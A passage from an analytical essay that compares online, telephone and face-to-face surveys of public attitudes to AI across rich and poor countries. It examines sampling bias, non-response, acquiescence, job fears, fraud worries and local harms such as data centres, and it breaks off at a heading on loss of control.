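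| Mexico | 69% | 13% | 53% | 106% |
| Nigeria | 80% | 20% | 56% | 107% |
| Brazil | 61% | 10% | 42% | 121% |

In the five high-income countries, the two surveys are consistent if a modest majority of the undecided lean towards excitement. In the five middle-income countries, the surveys fit together poorly. In three of these, Mexico, Nigeria and Brazil, reconciling them would require more than 100% of the undecided to lean one way, which is impossible. Sampling error could explain the excess in Mexico and Nigeria, but Brazil is well over the limit.

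The simplest explanation for the pattern is that online respondents in poorer countries are unusually keen on AI. The surveys differed in wording and were about half a year apart, but this was true in rich countries too. People may also answer a visiting interviewer differently from an online survey, and undecided people in poorer countries may lean more towards excitement.

Brazil also shows that coverage error is only part of the problem. Most Brazilian adults are online, so the offline minority is too small to explain such a large discrepancy. Brazilians who join survey panels probably also differ from other Brazilian internet users, and wider internet access won't fix this self-selection.

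Pew's survey also has a large gap, since it included no low-income countries. Kenya, with a national income of about $2,200 per person, was among the poorest of the 25 countries surveyed. The survey therefore adds good evidence about ordinary people in India, Kenya and Nigeria, but none about people in Mozambique or the Democratic Republic of Congo.

### South Africa in four surveys

South Africa is a good place to compare methods because it also has a detailed national survey. The Human Sciences Research Council, a public research institute, has run the South African Social Attitudes Survey every year since 2003. *Beyond the hype* (Junck, Maliti and colleagues, 2025) reports on a set of AI questions in the 2024/25 round. Fieldworkers interviewed more than 3,000 people across all nine provinces, in towns and the countryside, and let them answer in their preferred official language.

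According to The Conversation's *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025), 37% of South Africans had never heard of AI and another 36% had heard of it but knew very little. About 47% thought its effect on society was largely positive, and 40% had no clear leaning.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos for Google | Autumn 2025 | Online | 65% more excited, 36% more concerned |
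| Pew | Early 2025 | Face to face | 18% more excited, 30% more concerned, 42% equally both, 10% no answer |
| Social Attitudes Survey | 2024/25 | Face to face | 47% largely positive, 40% no clear leaning |
| World Risk Poll | 2021 | Random sample of Southern Africa as a region | 24% mostly help, 37% mostly harm |

The two face-to-face surveys of South Africa found similar awareness of AI. Pew found that 34% had heard nothing at all about AI, compared with 37% in the national survey. The results were close even though different teams ran the surveys and asked different questions, so it is fairly safe to conclude that about a third of South African adults had not heard of AI in early 2025.

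Online respondents were very different. In the 2025 AI Monitor, 77% of South African respondents told Ipsos they had a good understanding of AI, one of the highest figures in the world. The survey for Google found that 70% of its South African respondents had used an AI chatbot, which the news site iAfrica reported as 70% of "adults in South Africa".

The 70% who had used a chatbot more likely represent South Africans who answer online surveys than all South African adults. If 70% of all adults had used a chatbot and 37% had never heard of AI, some people would have to be in both groups. That is possible, because people can use a chatbot inside a messaging app without knowing that it is AI. Awareness also probably rose in the months between the surveys, which could explain some of the mismatch.

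The face-to-face surveys found less enthusiasm for AI than the online ones, but not hostility. In the national survey of South Africans, 47% were positive about AI, and at most about 13% can have thought its effect was largely negative. The 47% may be a share of everyone surveyed or only of the 63% who had heard of AI, in which case about 30% of the whole population was positive.

The regional figures from 2021 are more negative, with more people expecting harm than help. But they include South Africa's neighbours, and the question was about machines or robots, so the difference between 2021 and 2025 does not show that South Africans have warmed to AI.

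### People with no opinion

In Pew's survey, 26% of Indians gave no answer when asked whether they were excited or concerned about AI. The figure was 20% in Nigeria and Turkey, 10% in Kenya and South Africa, and 1% in the United States.

Analysts can recalculate the results without the people who have no opinion. For India, that would raise the share who were more excited from 16% to 22% and the share who were more concerned from 19% to 26%, but the new figures would describe only Indians with an opinion.

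The people who drop out are not a random selection, either. Poushter and colleagues found that in several countries, older people, people with less education and people who go online less often were less likely to respond. Leaving out their non-answers therefore adds a bias similar to coverage error, because it removes many of the poorer and less connected people the pollster had managed to reach.

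Online polls can hide the problem entirely. When Ipsos asked about AI's effect on medicine, Americans were far more likely than Nigerians to say they didn't know. In Pew's survey, by contrast, Nigerians often had no answer. The questions differed, but the reversal is another sign that Nigerians on online panels are unusually familiar with AI.

People with no opinion are a problem for premise 2 of the argument from optimism, that the respondents include the worst-off or can stand for them. Someone who has never heard of AI has neither welcomed nor objected to it. When a third of a country has no opinion, a majority of the remaining people may be less than half the population.

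### Gallup's 2026 questions

Gallup is asking about AI again in its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. Its partner on the AI questions is Microsoft, which sells AI products. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* reports that, to test the draft questions, local interviewers asked 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain what the questions meant to them. The interviews took place in November and December 2025, and the group included both AI users and non-users.

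Most people took "AI" to mean chatbots. An abstract definition, about computers doing things that usually require human thinking, confused people more than it helped. Gallup's final definition lists common uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and names tools that people in each country are likely to know. The 2021 wording referred to machines and robots. If Kenyans turn out to be more positive than they were then, it may be partly because they now picture ChatGPT.

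Gallup also tried asking whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future. Many refused to choose. One Indian woman said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A South African businessman called ChatGPT his company's fifteenth employee, but he was uneasy about jobs in his country and feared that AI would kill people. Gallup therefore decided to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling. This lets people express mixed views, but it also makes the results more susceptible to bias from respondents who tend to say yes to whatever an interviewer asks.

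Perhaps the most important choice was to begin by asking whether people have heard of AI. Those who haven't will skip the questions about whether they use it and how they feel about it. This is sensible, because people will often give an opinion on something they have never heard of if an interviewer asks for one. But it means the percentages for those questions describe only people who have heard of AI. In a country like Kenya, where about half of adults had heard of AI in 2025, if 60% of those asked were happy about it, they would make up only about 30% of all adults. Anyone comparing countries will need to look at the awareness figures first.

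People who had heard of AI but never used it often gave thoughtful answers in the test interviews. One explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. If answers in the full survey are as thoughtful, Gallup will have usable opinions from many people whom online panels rarely reach. Lau and Nugroho are cautious, and say Gallup will keep checking how well these people understand the questions.

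Even a random national sample usually contains few extremely poor people. If 5% of a country's adults are extremely poor, a sample of 1,000 will include about 50 of them, and the margin of error for that group will be about 14 points either way. If half are extremely poor, the sample will include about 500, and the margin will be about 4 points. The best evidence about extremely poor people would come from random samples in the poorest countries, or from combining the responses of poor people across many countries. The World Poll could allow both, since it asks about household income.

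## Why poorer countries report more optimism and poorer people report less

In online polls, people in poorer countries tend to be more hopeful about AI than people in richer ones. Within a country, though, richer people are often more hopeful than poorer people. In the 2026 AI Monitor, Ipsos found that respondents with high incomes were the least nervous about AI and the most positive.

The pattern is similar for education, including in samples that reach people who are offline. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, report that in about half of 25 countries, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life. In several of those countries they were also less likely to answer the question, so the gap must be wider among people who did answer.

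Pew Research Center (2025) defines "less education" differently depending on a country's income level. In middle-income countries, the less educated are people who did not reach upper secondary school. In high-income countries, they also include people who finished upper secondary school and stopped there. This is a sensible way to compare Kenyans with other Kenyans, but the "less educated" in Kenya and in Germany are not similar groups.

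In Europe, people who identify as working class more often see generative AI as a threat to their jobs, according to the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*.

### What a national figure can hide

The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring facts about individuals from averages over groups. Suppose a country has 1,000 people, and 70% of the richest 900 are in favour of AI but only 30% of the poorest 100 are. That makes 630 + 30 = 660 supporters, so a pollster would correctly report that 66% of the country is in favour. But most of the poorest people are against it, and prioritarians would give their interests the most weight.

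In this example, a majority of the country supports AI whatever the poorest 100 people think. National support would be 63% if all of them opposed AI and 73% if all of them supported it.

The opposite inference is also a mistake. Here are two invented countries in which poorer people are less hopeful than richer people:

| | Richer half | Poorer half | National figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer country | 80% | 60% | 70% |
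| Richer country | 50% | 30% | 40% |

People in the poorer half of the poorer country are still more hopeful about AI than people in the richer half of the richer country. So poor people may welcome AI even if they are less hopeful about it than their compatriots. To find out, researchers would need to survey enough poor people and report their answers separately.

### A survey that asked whether AI is good for humanity

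The World Values Survey, a long-running academic study of beliefs, includes a question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. The answers show a less clear pattern than the online polls. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed responses from 40,960 people in 24 countries, including Bangladesh, Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. It sorted the countries into three groups by people's values and social position, without using their answers about AI.

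| Group | Countries | Favourable, among people with a view | Favourable, counting people who had not heard of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 66% | about 54% |
| Mixed | Bolivia, Colombia, Guatemala, Ivory Coast, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57% | about 50% |
| Secular | Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61% | about 57% |

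Nine of the ten countries in the secular group are high-income, and all the countries in the other two groups are middle-income. Opinion in the secular group is more favourable than in one of the other groups and less favourable than in the other, so opinion does not simply become more favourable as income falls.

The last column is a rough calculation from the group averages. It leaves out people who answered "don't know" and treats people who had never heard of AI as not favourable. By this measure, the mostly rich group is slightly more favourable. None of the countries is low-income.

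Flanders and Nungsari also compared people within countries. They scored people's educational, economic and professional resources relative to their compatriots', and held ten other measures constant. In the mostly rich group, people with more resources were more likely to think AI is good for humanity. The two poorer groups showed no clear link.

This may be partly because the ten other measures included how much people use news, the internet and other sources of information. In the mixed group, people who used these more were more favourable to AI. Better-off people probably use them more, so holding information use constant could hide some of the effect of being better off.

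The study also divided respondents into eleven types, and two types with few resources differed in their views. Religious people with strict views on personal morality were the largest type, and 60% of those with a view were favourable, slightly above the overall figure of 57%. Among "disadvantaged order seekers", who take little part in civic life, 53% were favourable. On this evidence, the claim that poorer people are less hopeful than their compatriots is better established in rich countries than in poor ones.

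### Religion and discrimination

Religious people were less hopeful about AI in the 2021 World Risk Poll. Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that 32% of people who said religion was important in their daily lives expected AI to mostly help people in their country, compared with 48% of those who said it was not.

Part of the difference in optimism between more religious people and others comes from where they live. Only 17% of people in Eastern Asia, the most hopeful region, said religion was important to them. But the gap also exists within the United States, where 25% of more religious people and 43% of others expected AI to mostly help. Schooling and internet access don't explain it, since the figures were 47% and 64% among people worldwide who had internet access and post-secondary education.

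In the World Values Survey, the religious-traditional group of countries had the highest share of favourable answers among people with a view, so the pattern of more religious people being less hopeful does not hold between countries. Concluding from this that religion makes people like AI would be an ecological fallacy, because differences between countries may not hold between individuals.

Discrimination is another disadvantage that income figures miss. In 2021, among people who had experienced it because of their race, nationality, skin colour or sex, 35% expected AI to mostly help and 35% expected it to mostly harm. Among people who had not, the figures were 33% and 32%. Worldwide, people who had faced discrimination were more likely to have an opinion, but their opinions were hardly more negative. These figures leave out China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where Gallup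 could not ask about discrimination.

The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People who have experienced discrimination have stronger views on AI* lists 16 countries where people who had faced discrimination were at least 10 percentage points more likely than others to expect harm from AI. They include Afghanistan, Morocco, South Africa and Vietnam. Norway is also on the list, although Norwegians as a whole were among the most hopeful people in the world. There, 26% of people who had faced discrimination expected harm, compared with 14% of those who had not.

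### Expected gains and missing services

Part of the gap in optimism between poorer and richer countries comes from who answers online polls. The gap already appeared in the World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022), based on an Ipsos online survey of 19,054 adults in 28 countries in late 2021, but not in the 2021 World Risk Poll. The two polls also asked different questions and covered different sets of countries, so sampling is unlikely to explain all of the difference between their results.

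The study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries also found more optimism in less developed countries. The Economics Observatory gives no figure for the difference, but it reports three possible explanations from the study, which it describes as hard to test. In poorer countries, AI may look like a way to modernise industry and make up for missing skills. Workers in richer countries may know more about the dangers. Generative AI may also threaten the kinds of jobs that are more common in richer countries.

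Ipsos interprets the gap as a sign that people in emerging economies expect economic gains from AI and want to change the status quo. GZERO Media (2026), describing a June 2026 poll, also links optimism in countries such as Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil to economic expectations.

Researchers could test this reading by checking whether the gap in optimism shrinks when they compare people in rich and poor countries who have the same economic expectations. The Indian figures suggest that some of the gap would remain. In the 2025 AI Monitor, about two-thirds of Indian respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, but only about half expected it to improve the country's economy. People who have faced discrimination presumably have more reason than most to want the status quo to change, but in 2021 they were hardly more hopeful than others.

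Hope about technology in general may also explain some of the optimism about AI in poorer countries, but it does not seem to explain it in Bangladesh and Egypt. Flanders and Nungsari found that the best predictor of a favourable view of AI was the belief that science and technology make the world better. A person who scored one standard deviation higher on this belief was about 14 points more likely to think AI good for humanity in the mostly rich group of countries, and 8 points more likely in the mixed group. There was no clear link in the religious-traditional group, which includes Bangladesh and Egypt. People in that group had the least faith in science and the most favourable view of AI.

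A more specific possible explanation is that AI can stand in for doctors, teachers and other skilled people who are in short supply. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) found that optimism about AI tended to be higher in countries where senior professionals earn less (a correlation of −0.44 across 37 countries). It suggests that people in developing economies may believe AI lets less skilled workers do more skilled work.

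This correlation is weak evidence for that idea. Senior professionals earn less in countries where most people earn less, so the correlation would appear under almost any explanation of the gap. A better test would compare equally poor districts in one country, some with many doctors and some with very few.

Within countries, less educated people are often more worried about AI, which fits badly with the idea that need makes people optimistic. Poor people have the least access to doctors and tutors, so if the idea were right, they should be the keenest on a substitute. One possible reply is that poor people have not heard of these tools or doubt that they will ever get them. If so, need produces optimism only among people well enough off to use AI.

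### Jobs

Generative AI threatens a smaller share of jobs in poorer countries. The World Development Report 2026 finds that it could put 14.2% of jobs at risk of automation in high-income countries and 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones, according to BrandsIT's *AI will have a greater impact on the labour market*.

Brookings' *Are we ready to meet the expectations of AI for development?* estimates that AI could improve around 10% of jobs at every level of human development, while the share exposed to automation is about ten times lower in the least developed countries. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages*, which covers 108 countries, also finds that workers in low-income countries are much less exposed to AI, mainly because people with the same job title do different tasks there. For example, a clerk who keeps paper files is less exposed than one who works on a computer all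 day.

There are two reasons to doubt that lower job exposure to AI is the main explanation, although it would be reasonable for people in poorer countries to worry less because of it. The gap in online polls already existed in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The exposure figures also describe whole workforces, which in India include many farmers and labourers, while the Indians who answer online polls are more likely to work in offices.

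*What is Work For?* (2026), based on a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in four democracies, found that Indian respondents were optimistic but also unusually concerned about automation. Of them, 27% named AI as the greatest threat to their careers over the next decade. Danes were the least afraid that AI would replace them, although Denmark is a rich country with plenty of office work. A fairer test would compare people who do the same job, such as accountants in Lagos and London.

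### Knowledge, age and the media

People in poorer countries may be hopeful because they know less about the risks. Pew's figures on awareness showed that they have heard less about AI.

Within many countries, Poushter and colleagues found that people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. This is evidence against the idea that hearing about AI puts people off, but it is not decisive. People who like AI may seek out news about it, and people can hear a lot about chatbots without hearing about their dangers. Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* mentions earlier research in which trust in AI fell as people learned more about how it works. The best way to separate these possibilities would be an experiment that gave randomly chosen groups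 of people in several countries the same information about risks.

Poorer countries also have younger populations, and younger people worry less about AI. In Britain, 46% of people aged 50 or over were more concerned than excited, compared with 31% of those aged 18 to 34. In Greece the gap was 41 points.

Age can explain only a little of the difference between countries. If one country had 25 percentage points more young adults than another, and correspondingly fewer older ones, Britain's 15-point gap in concern between younger and older adults would make its national level of concern about 4 points lower (0.25 × 15). The Greek gap would make it about 10 points lower. In Pew's survey, India and the United States were 31 points apart. The gap between countries also remained after the Melbourne researchers controlled for age and education.

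Young people in poorer countries may also worry about different things from young people in rich ones. The South African technology site Stuff describes a survey in which British participants more often limited their use of AI for ethical reasons, while participants in lower-income countries mentioned weak internet connections and a lack of digital skills.

Media coverage is the hardest explanation to judge. If newspapers in rich countries write more about lost jobs and deepfakes, and those in poorer countries write more about growth, readers could form different impressions of the same technology. The World Values Survey measures how often people follow the news, but not what they read or hear about AI. A test would need to measure the tone of coverage in each country, then check whether the views of people who follow the news closely match that tone more than those of other people in the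 same country.

### Trust in government and democracy

Stanford HAI reports that people in Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. People would plausibly welcome a powerful technology more readily if they expected the state to handle it well. In the World Values Survey, people in the mostly rich group and the mixed group were more favourable to AI when they had more confidence in institutions.

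Trust in institutions explains optimism in Singapore or Indonesia better than it does in poorer countries generally. The mixed group, which includes Nigeria, Kenya and Peru, had relatively low confidence in institutions. If trust were the main cause, these countries should be among the less optimistic ones. They were among the less optimistic in the World Values Survey, but Nigeria ranks near the top for optimism in online polls.

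Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, used the Melbourne and KPMG data from 47 countries and found that people in less democratic countries accept and trust AI more. They suggest that people who live with opaque decisions by the authorities may get used to them, and so mind opaque decisions by machines less.

Accounting for democracy scores reduced the extra acceptance and trust in emerging economies by 35–40%. The link between democracy scores and acceptance remained when China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were excluded, and when the scores came from 2017, before the AI boom.

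Controlling for demographics and AI literacy made the difference between emerging and advanced economies small or statistically insignificant. This does not fully explain the gap, because the demographic controls include national income per person, which is much of what separates emerging economies from advanced ones.

AI literacy is also hard to interpret, because people who like AI are more likely to learn to use it. The full model uses about a dozen variables to explain differences among only 47 countries. The 35–40% figure is more informative, though it is also a correlation. People in less free countries may also be more careful about criticising something their government promotes.

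Rice and Wu, in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, studied 32,330 adults in 20 economies and examined factors including education, religiousness, institutional trust and support for science. According to Flanders and Nungsari, most of the individual-level effects in that study were small. The gap between countries probably has no single cause. Who answers the polls, the political system and general hopefulness each seem to explain part of it, while age explains little.

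### People who agree with everything

Some of the gap may come from how people answer survey questions rather than from what they think of AI. AI Monitor respondents say whether they agree with a list of statements, and the tendency to agree with any statement, called acquiescence, is stronger in some countries than in others.

Researchers can detect acquiescence by asking about a statement and its opposite, for example "AI has more benefits than drawbacks" and "AI has more drawbacks than benefits". Nobody can consistently agree with both. Suppose a share *a* of people agree with everything, and among the rest a share *p* really think the benefits are greater, while the others think the drawbacks are. Then:

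agree with the first statement = a + (1 − a) × p

agree with the opposite statement = a + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

The shares of people who agree with a statement and with its opposite add up to 1 + *a*, where *a* is the share who agree with everything. If 80% of people in one country agree that the benefits are greater and 50% agree with the opposite, the total is 130%, so *a* is 30%. Among everyone else, the share who think the benefits are greater is (80 − 30) / 70, or about 71%. In a country where the answers are 40% and 60%, *a* is zero and the true figure is 40%. Correcting for people who agree with everything therefore reduces the gap between the two countries from 40 points to about 31.

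Researchers can also measure how often each person agrees with a long list of unrelated statements and adjust for it, or avoid the problem by asking people to choose between two descriptions.

India is a good place to check whether survey respondents agree with statements regardless of content. In the 2026 AI Monitor, the share of Indian respondents who said they were excited about AI and the share who said they were nervous about it add up to 142%, so at least 42% must have reported both feelings. If the two feelings were opposites, those respondents would be agreeing with contradictory statements.

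But a person can sincerely feel both. In Britain the same two figures add up to only 91%, so the formula would give a negative number of people who agree with everything. Real ambivalence and acquiescence would look the same in the Indian data.

Other evidence suggests that at least some of the ambivalence is real. Pew offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer rather than asking people to agree with a statement. Among those who answered, about 53% of Indians and about 38% of Americans chose it, though some may have picked this middle answer because they had no firm view.

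Indians also report a lot of fear in other studies. For *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues asked people about AI in six occupations. A summary, *Fears about artificial intelligence*, lists India, Saudi Arabia and the United States among the more fearful countries, especially about AI judges and doctors.

Correcting for acquiescence would not necessarily make Indians look less positive overall, because it lowers the share who are nervous as well as the share who are excited. If 20% of Indian respondents agreed with everything, about 74% of the rest were excited and 54% were nervous. The uncorrected British figures are 29% and 62%. Indians would still be far more excited than Britons, and would now be somewhat less nervous too, which is closer to what Pew found.

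India's switch from face-to-face to online interviews may matter here too, since people may be more willing to agree with an interviewer in person than with a statement on a screen.

### Whether the questions mean the same thing everywhere

People who speak different languages may understand the same question differently, even if they never agree with statements just to be polite. If the usual translation of "nervous" is a milder word in one language than in another, people with the same feelings will give different answers.

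Statisticians test for this by asking several related questions and checking whether the answers fit together the same way in each country. To compare national averages, they also need to show that people with the same underlying attitude would give the same answers wherever they live, a demanding condition called scalar invariance. A scale can work well within every country and still fail this condition, for example if people in one country mark everything a point higher.

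According to Kiss and Rosa-García, answers within each of the Melbourne survey's scales are consistent with each other. This shows that the questions on a scale measure something in common, but not that a score of 5 out of 7 means the same thing in Lagos as in Oslo.

Flanders and Nungsari say that their checks on the World Values Survey do not establish that its translations are equivalent. The data record nobody in Morocco or Singapore as not having heard of AI, which may reflect how the question was translated or asked. They also found that small differences in how answers are recorded can have large effects. Counting "don't know" answers as having no view changed one country's share of people with a view by 32 points.

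## Which risks people in poorer countries name

People can think AI will do more good than harm and still expect to lose their jobs to it. In the AI Monitor (Ipsos, 2026), 80% of workers in Thailand said AI tools had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with an average of 62% across all countries surveyed. But 64% of workers in Thailand also thought AI could replace their current job within five years, so at least 44% must have said both.

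In Melbourne Business School's 47-country survey, people in emerging and advanced economies were about equally concerned about AI's risks, but those in emerging economies were more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks. This suggests that people in poorer countries are optimistic about AI even though they see its dangers.

### Losing a job to AI

Workers in several middle-income countries are more afraid of losing their jobs to AI than Americans are. In the same Ipsos survey, 58% of workers in India and 46% in South Africa thought AI was likely to replace their job within five years, compared with 25% in the United States.

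Estimates of the jobs at risk show the opposite pattern, probably because they cover whole workforces, while many of Ipsos's Indian respondents are likely to be office workers. These respondents' fear may be reasonable, but it does not show what Indian farm labourers expect. A tendency to agree with survey statements could also have raised the Indian figure.

The wording of the question also matters a great deal. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of internet users in India and South Korea agreed that AI might replace their jobs, as did about half in China and the United States. The American figure is roughly double Ipsos's, probably because people agree more readily that something "might" happen than that it is likely within five years. Indians were more worried than Americans in both surveys, but the gap was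 33 points in Ipsos's and about 17 in S&P's. South Koreans were as worried as Indians in the S&P survey, so low national income can't be the whole explanation.

During 2025, the expectation that AI would cause many job losses nationwide grew mainly in rich countries. Late that year, Ipsos (2025) asked 23,642 people online in 30 countries how likely it was that AI would cause many job losses in their country. Compared with a year earlier, the share who thought it likely had risen by an average of about 4 points in the high-income countries and fallen by about 1 point in the middle-income ones. It had risen by 9 points in Britain and 8 in the United States, but by only 4 in South Africa and 3 in India, and it had fallen by 7 points in Brazil and 9 in Indonesia.

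People can also be hopeful about their own work but pessimistic about other people's. In 2025, more than 6,000 people in 70 countries took part in Global Dialogues, an online series run by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. In the project's *How the World Lives with AI*, 55% expected AI to make good jobs harder to find and 28% expected it to make them easier to find. But 53% thought AI would improve their community's well-being, and 23% thought it would make it worse. The sample averages fewer than 100 people per country, which is too few to compare individual countries, such as Kenya and Canada.

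### What the UNDP found by telephone

The best evidence on work that doesn't come from online panels is the UNDP's survey. Pollsters called random telephone numbers in 19 of the 21 countries listed in the UNDP's slides, *A matter of choice*. They interviewed people in 36 languages between November 2024 and January 2025 and asked them 19 questions.

The UNDP groups countries by its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. Five of the countries are in the two lower groups: Bangladesh, Comoros, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. None is low-income by the World Bank's definition, but they include three of the eight countries where half of the world's extremely poor people live.

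The table comes from the survey results in UNDP's *A matter of choice* (2025), the overview of that year's Human Development Report. Each figure is an average of the shares of respondents who used AI, or expected to use it, for education, for health and for work.

| Level of human development | Countries in the survey | Used AI in past month | Expected to use it within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | 5 | 14% | 66% |
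| High | 8 | 24% | 69% |
| Very high | 8 | 19% | 46% |

Few people in the five poorest countries had used AI, so most people's expectations of it there must have come from what they had heard. By contrast, most of the Indians and Nigerians in online polls already used AI.

The UNDP asked separately whether people expected AI to automate their work (do tasks they now do) and to augment it (help them do their work). Across the 21 countries, 61% expected augmentation and 51% expected automation. Nearly four in ten expected both. That leaves about 22% who expected only augmentation, about 12% who expected only automation, and a little over a quarter who expected neither or had no view. These averages weight every country equally, so the answers of 1,002 people in Comoros count as much as those of 1,030 people in India.

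More people in the low and medium group than in richer countries expected automation, augmentation and higher productivity. They seem to expect AI to change work more overall, which fits the Thai results. Their answers could also reflect a tendency to say yes to interviewers, which the UNDP's figures alone can't rule out.

The preference for augmentation held across occupations, including farm work and unskilled work. This finding is useful because online polls reach few farm labourers. But the UNDP divided each national sample into seven occupational groups, so an average group would have about 150 people and a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the figure for a single group in one country, such as Nigerian farmers.

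UNDP's press release *Human Development progress slows to a 35-year low* reported that only 13% of respondents feared that AI could lead to job losses. This is far below the 64% in Thailand, possibly because the two figures count different groups. The 13% is very close to the share who expected automation without augmentation, and may be the same people. If so, it leaves out everyone who expects AI to take over some of their tasks and help with others. Many of them could also fear for their jobs, since an employer whose clerks each do twice as much may need half as many clerks.

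### Jobs that may never appear

Automation may threaten very poor people's future jobs more than their current ones, so questions about a respondent's current job may miss the larger danger. A landless labourer in Bihar is unlikely to lose harvesting work to a chatbot, but automation could mean that the garment factory or call centre where the labourer's daughter might have worked is never built.

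The UNDP takes this danger seriously. It argues that it is getting harder for countries to create jobs and reduce poverty by manufacturing for export, as many have done. It blames too little outside finance, trade tensions, and fewer openings in manufacturing, which it attributes partly to automation. Pedro Conceição, the UNDP report's lead author, writes for Brookings that job opportunities are already disappearing across lower-income countries, which in his view makes it urgent to meet people's high expectations of AI. He adds that most jobs fall into "the big unknown", because AI could either help the people who do them or replace them.

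Ipsos's question about job losses across the country comes closer to covering this danger, but "lost" still suggests jobs that people already have. To measure the fear properly, pollsters would have to ask parents in poor households whether they expect their children to find better work than their own, and whether AI changes that expectation.

### Stolen data and fraud

Worry about personal data was strongest in poorer regions even before ChatGPT. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, interviewers asked internet users how worried they were that someone would steal their personal information online. Worldwide, about two in five were very worried. Lloyd's Register Foundation found majorities who were very worried in five regions:

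| Region | Very worried about theft of personal information |
|---|---|
| Central and Western Africa | 62% |
| Southeastern Asia | 61% |
| Southern Africa | 60% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 56% |
| Eastern Africa | 54% |

Worry was higher on average in countries with a weaker rule of law, where victims are presumably less likely to get their money back. It was also higher among people who were less financially secure. A theft of $50 would cost someone living on $3 a day more than two weeks' consumption.

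These figures cover only internet users, who were a small minority in some of these regions. In Central and Western Africa, 27% of people had been online in the past month. People who are offline can still be harmed by identity theft or phone fraud, but the interviewers did not ask them this question.

Afrobarometer, a research network that surveys public opinion in Africa, has more recent data from telephone interviews in Angola, Benin, Ivory Coast, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal and Tanzania. *Africans are increasingly online* (2026) reports that 52% of respondents were concerned about the security of their personal information online, and 81% thought mobile phones were more vulnerable to harmful activity than computers and other devices. The latter is a serious concern because most respondents go online mainly by phone.

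Only 32% of respondents said they were somewhat or very familiar with tools and skills for protecting their privacy. Most said they used strong passwords, but only a third used two-factor authentication, in which a website asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. To learn about online safety, 62% relied on friends and family.

The 52% doesn't show that worry has fallen since 2021, because the two surveys asked different questions in different countries. Neither figure measures fear of AI, but both matter here because AI makes some kinds of fraud cheaper, such as imitating a relative's voice or writing a convincing message in a local language. If AI-assisted fraud spreads, it will reach people who were already worried and who mostly don't know how to defend themselves.

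### AI without a human in charge

Many people who welcome AI as a helper don't want it to work unsupervised. In 2021, Lloyd's Register Foundation found that 27% of people worldwide would feel safe in a car without a human driver, while 65% would not. The share who would feel safe was no higher than 45% in any country, even in Eastern Asia, where most people expected AI to mostly help.

In the face-to-face survey of South Africa, some respondents who saw AI's effects as broadly positive still objected to a machine looking after people or teaching children with no human supervising it.

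Participants in the Global Dialogues made a similar distinction for children. About 81% considered AI a valuable educational tool, but 87% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it, and 73% wanted adults to actively discourage attachment. The Collective Intelligence Project says they wanted "a tutor, not a friend". Parents were somewhat less strict than other adults, and 55% of them used AI companions.

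These limits could make it harder for AI to stand in for missing professionals. A rule that a doctor must check an AI's diagnosis is easy to follow in a city hospital, but in a village with no doctor it may mean no diagnosis at all. Arora, who thinks that flawed help is better than none, would presumably want to relax the rule there. The surveys don't show whether villagers would agree, because people who want a human in charge might not insist on one if the alternative were no help. A fairer survey question would describe the choice between an unchecked AI diagnosis and none.

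Ipsos' survey *AI in the Future* (2026) compares India, the Philippines, Brazil, France and the United States, and lists India among the three countries where people were most likely to worry about losing human skills or creativity. This ranking deserves little weight, because Ipsos also lists India and the United States among the three countries where people were least likely to choose that concern. With only five countries, both lists can't be right unless some countries were tied.

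### Data centres and data work

National polls tend to miss harms from AI that affect only small groups of people. In Chile and Mexico, residents have opposed data centres near their homes. In Kenya and the Philippines, workers who label data and check content for AI companies have objected to their working conditions.

Data centres use water to cool their servers. UNDP's full 2025 Human Development Report, *A Matter of Choice*, describes a dramatic rise in this use that has in some cases led to local disputes.

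The 71% of Indian respondents who told Ipsos that AI's benefits to society outweigh its environmental costs probably included few people whose wells had run dry beside a data centre. If 20,000 people in a country of 20 million lived close enough to a data centre to lose water to it, a random sample of 1,000 would include one of them on average. Even if all 20,000 were furious, national support would change by at most 0.1 percentage points.

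Protests can show that some people believe they are being harmed, and why, but protesters are self-selected. A march in Santiago is no better than an online panel at measuring what Chileans think about AI, and is probably worse. Someone can also oppose a data centre in one place while using ChatGPT every day and being content for the company to build somewhere with more water.

Data workers' complaints also need careful interpretation, because someone who objects to how companies develop AI could favour either faster or slower development. The UNDP notes that AI systems rely on human labour throughout their supply chain, and it sees collective bargaining as a way to make this work decent. A Kenyan who labels images for low pay may want a higher wage and a contract, and may be much worse off if the work disappears.

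Both groups matter to the argument from optimism because, if frontier development speeds up, companies will probably build more data centres, and people living near them will bear burdens that the national majority does not. Prioritarians would want to know how poor these neighbours are before weighing the majority's enthusiasm against those burdens.

### Loss of control and catastrophe

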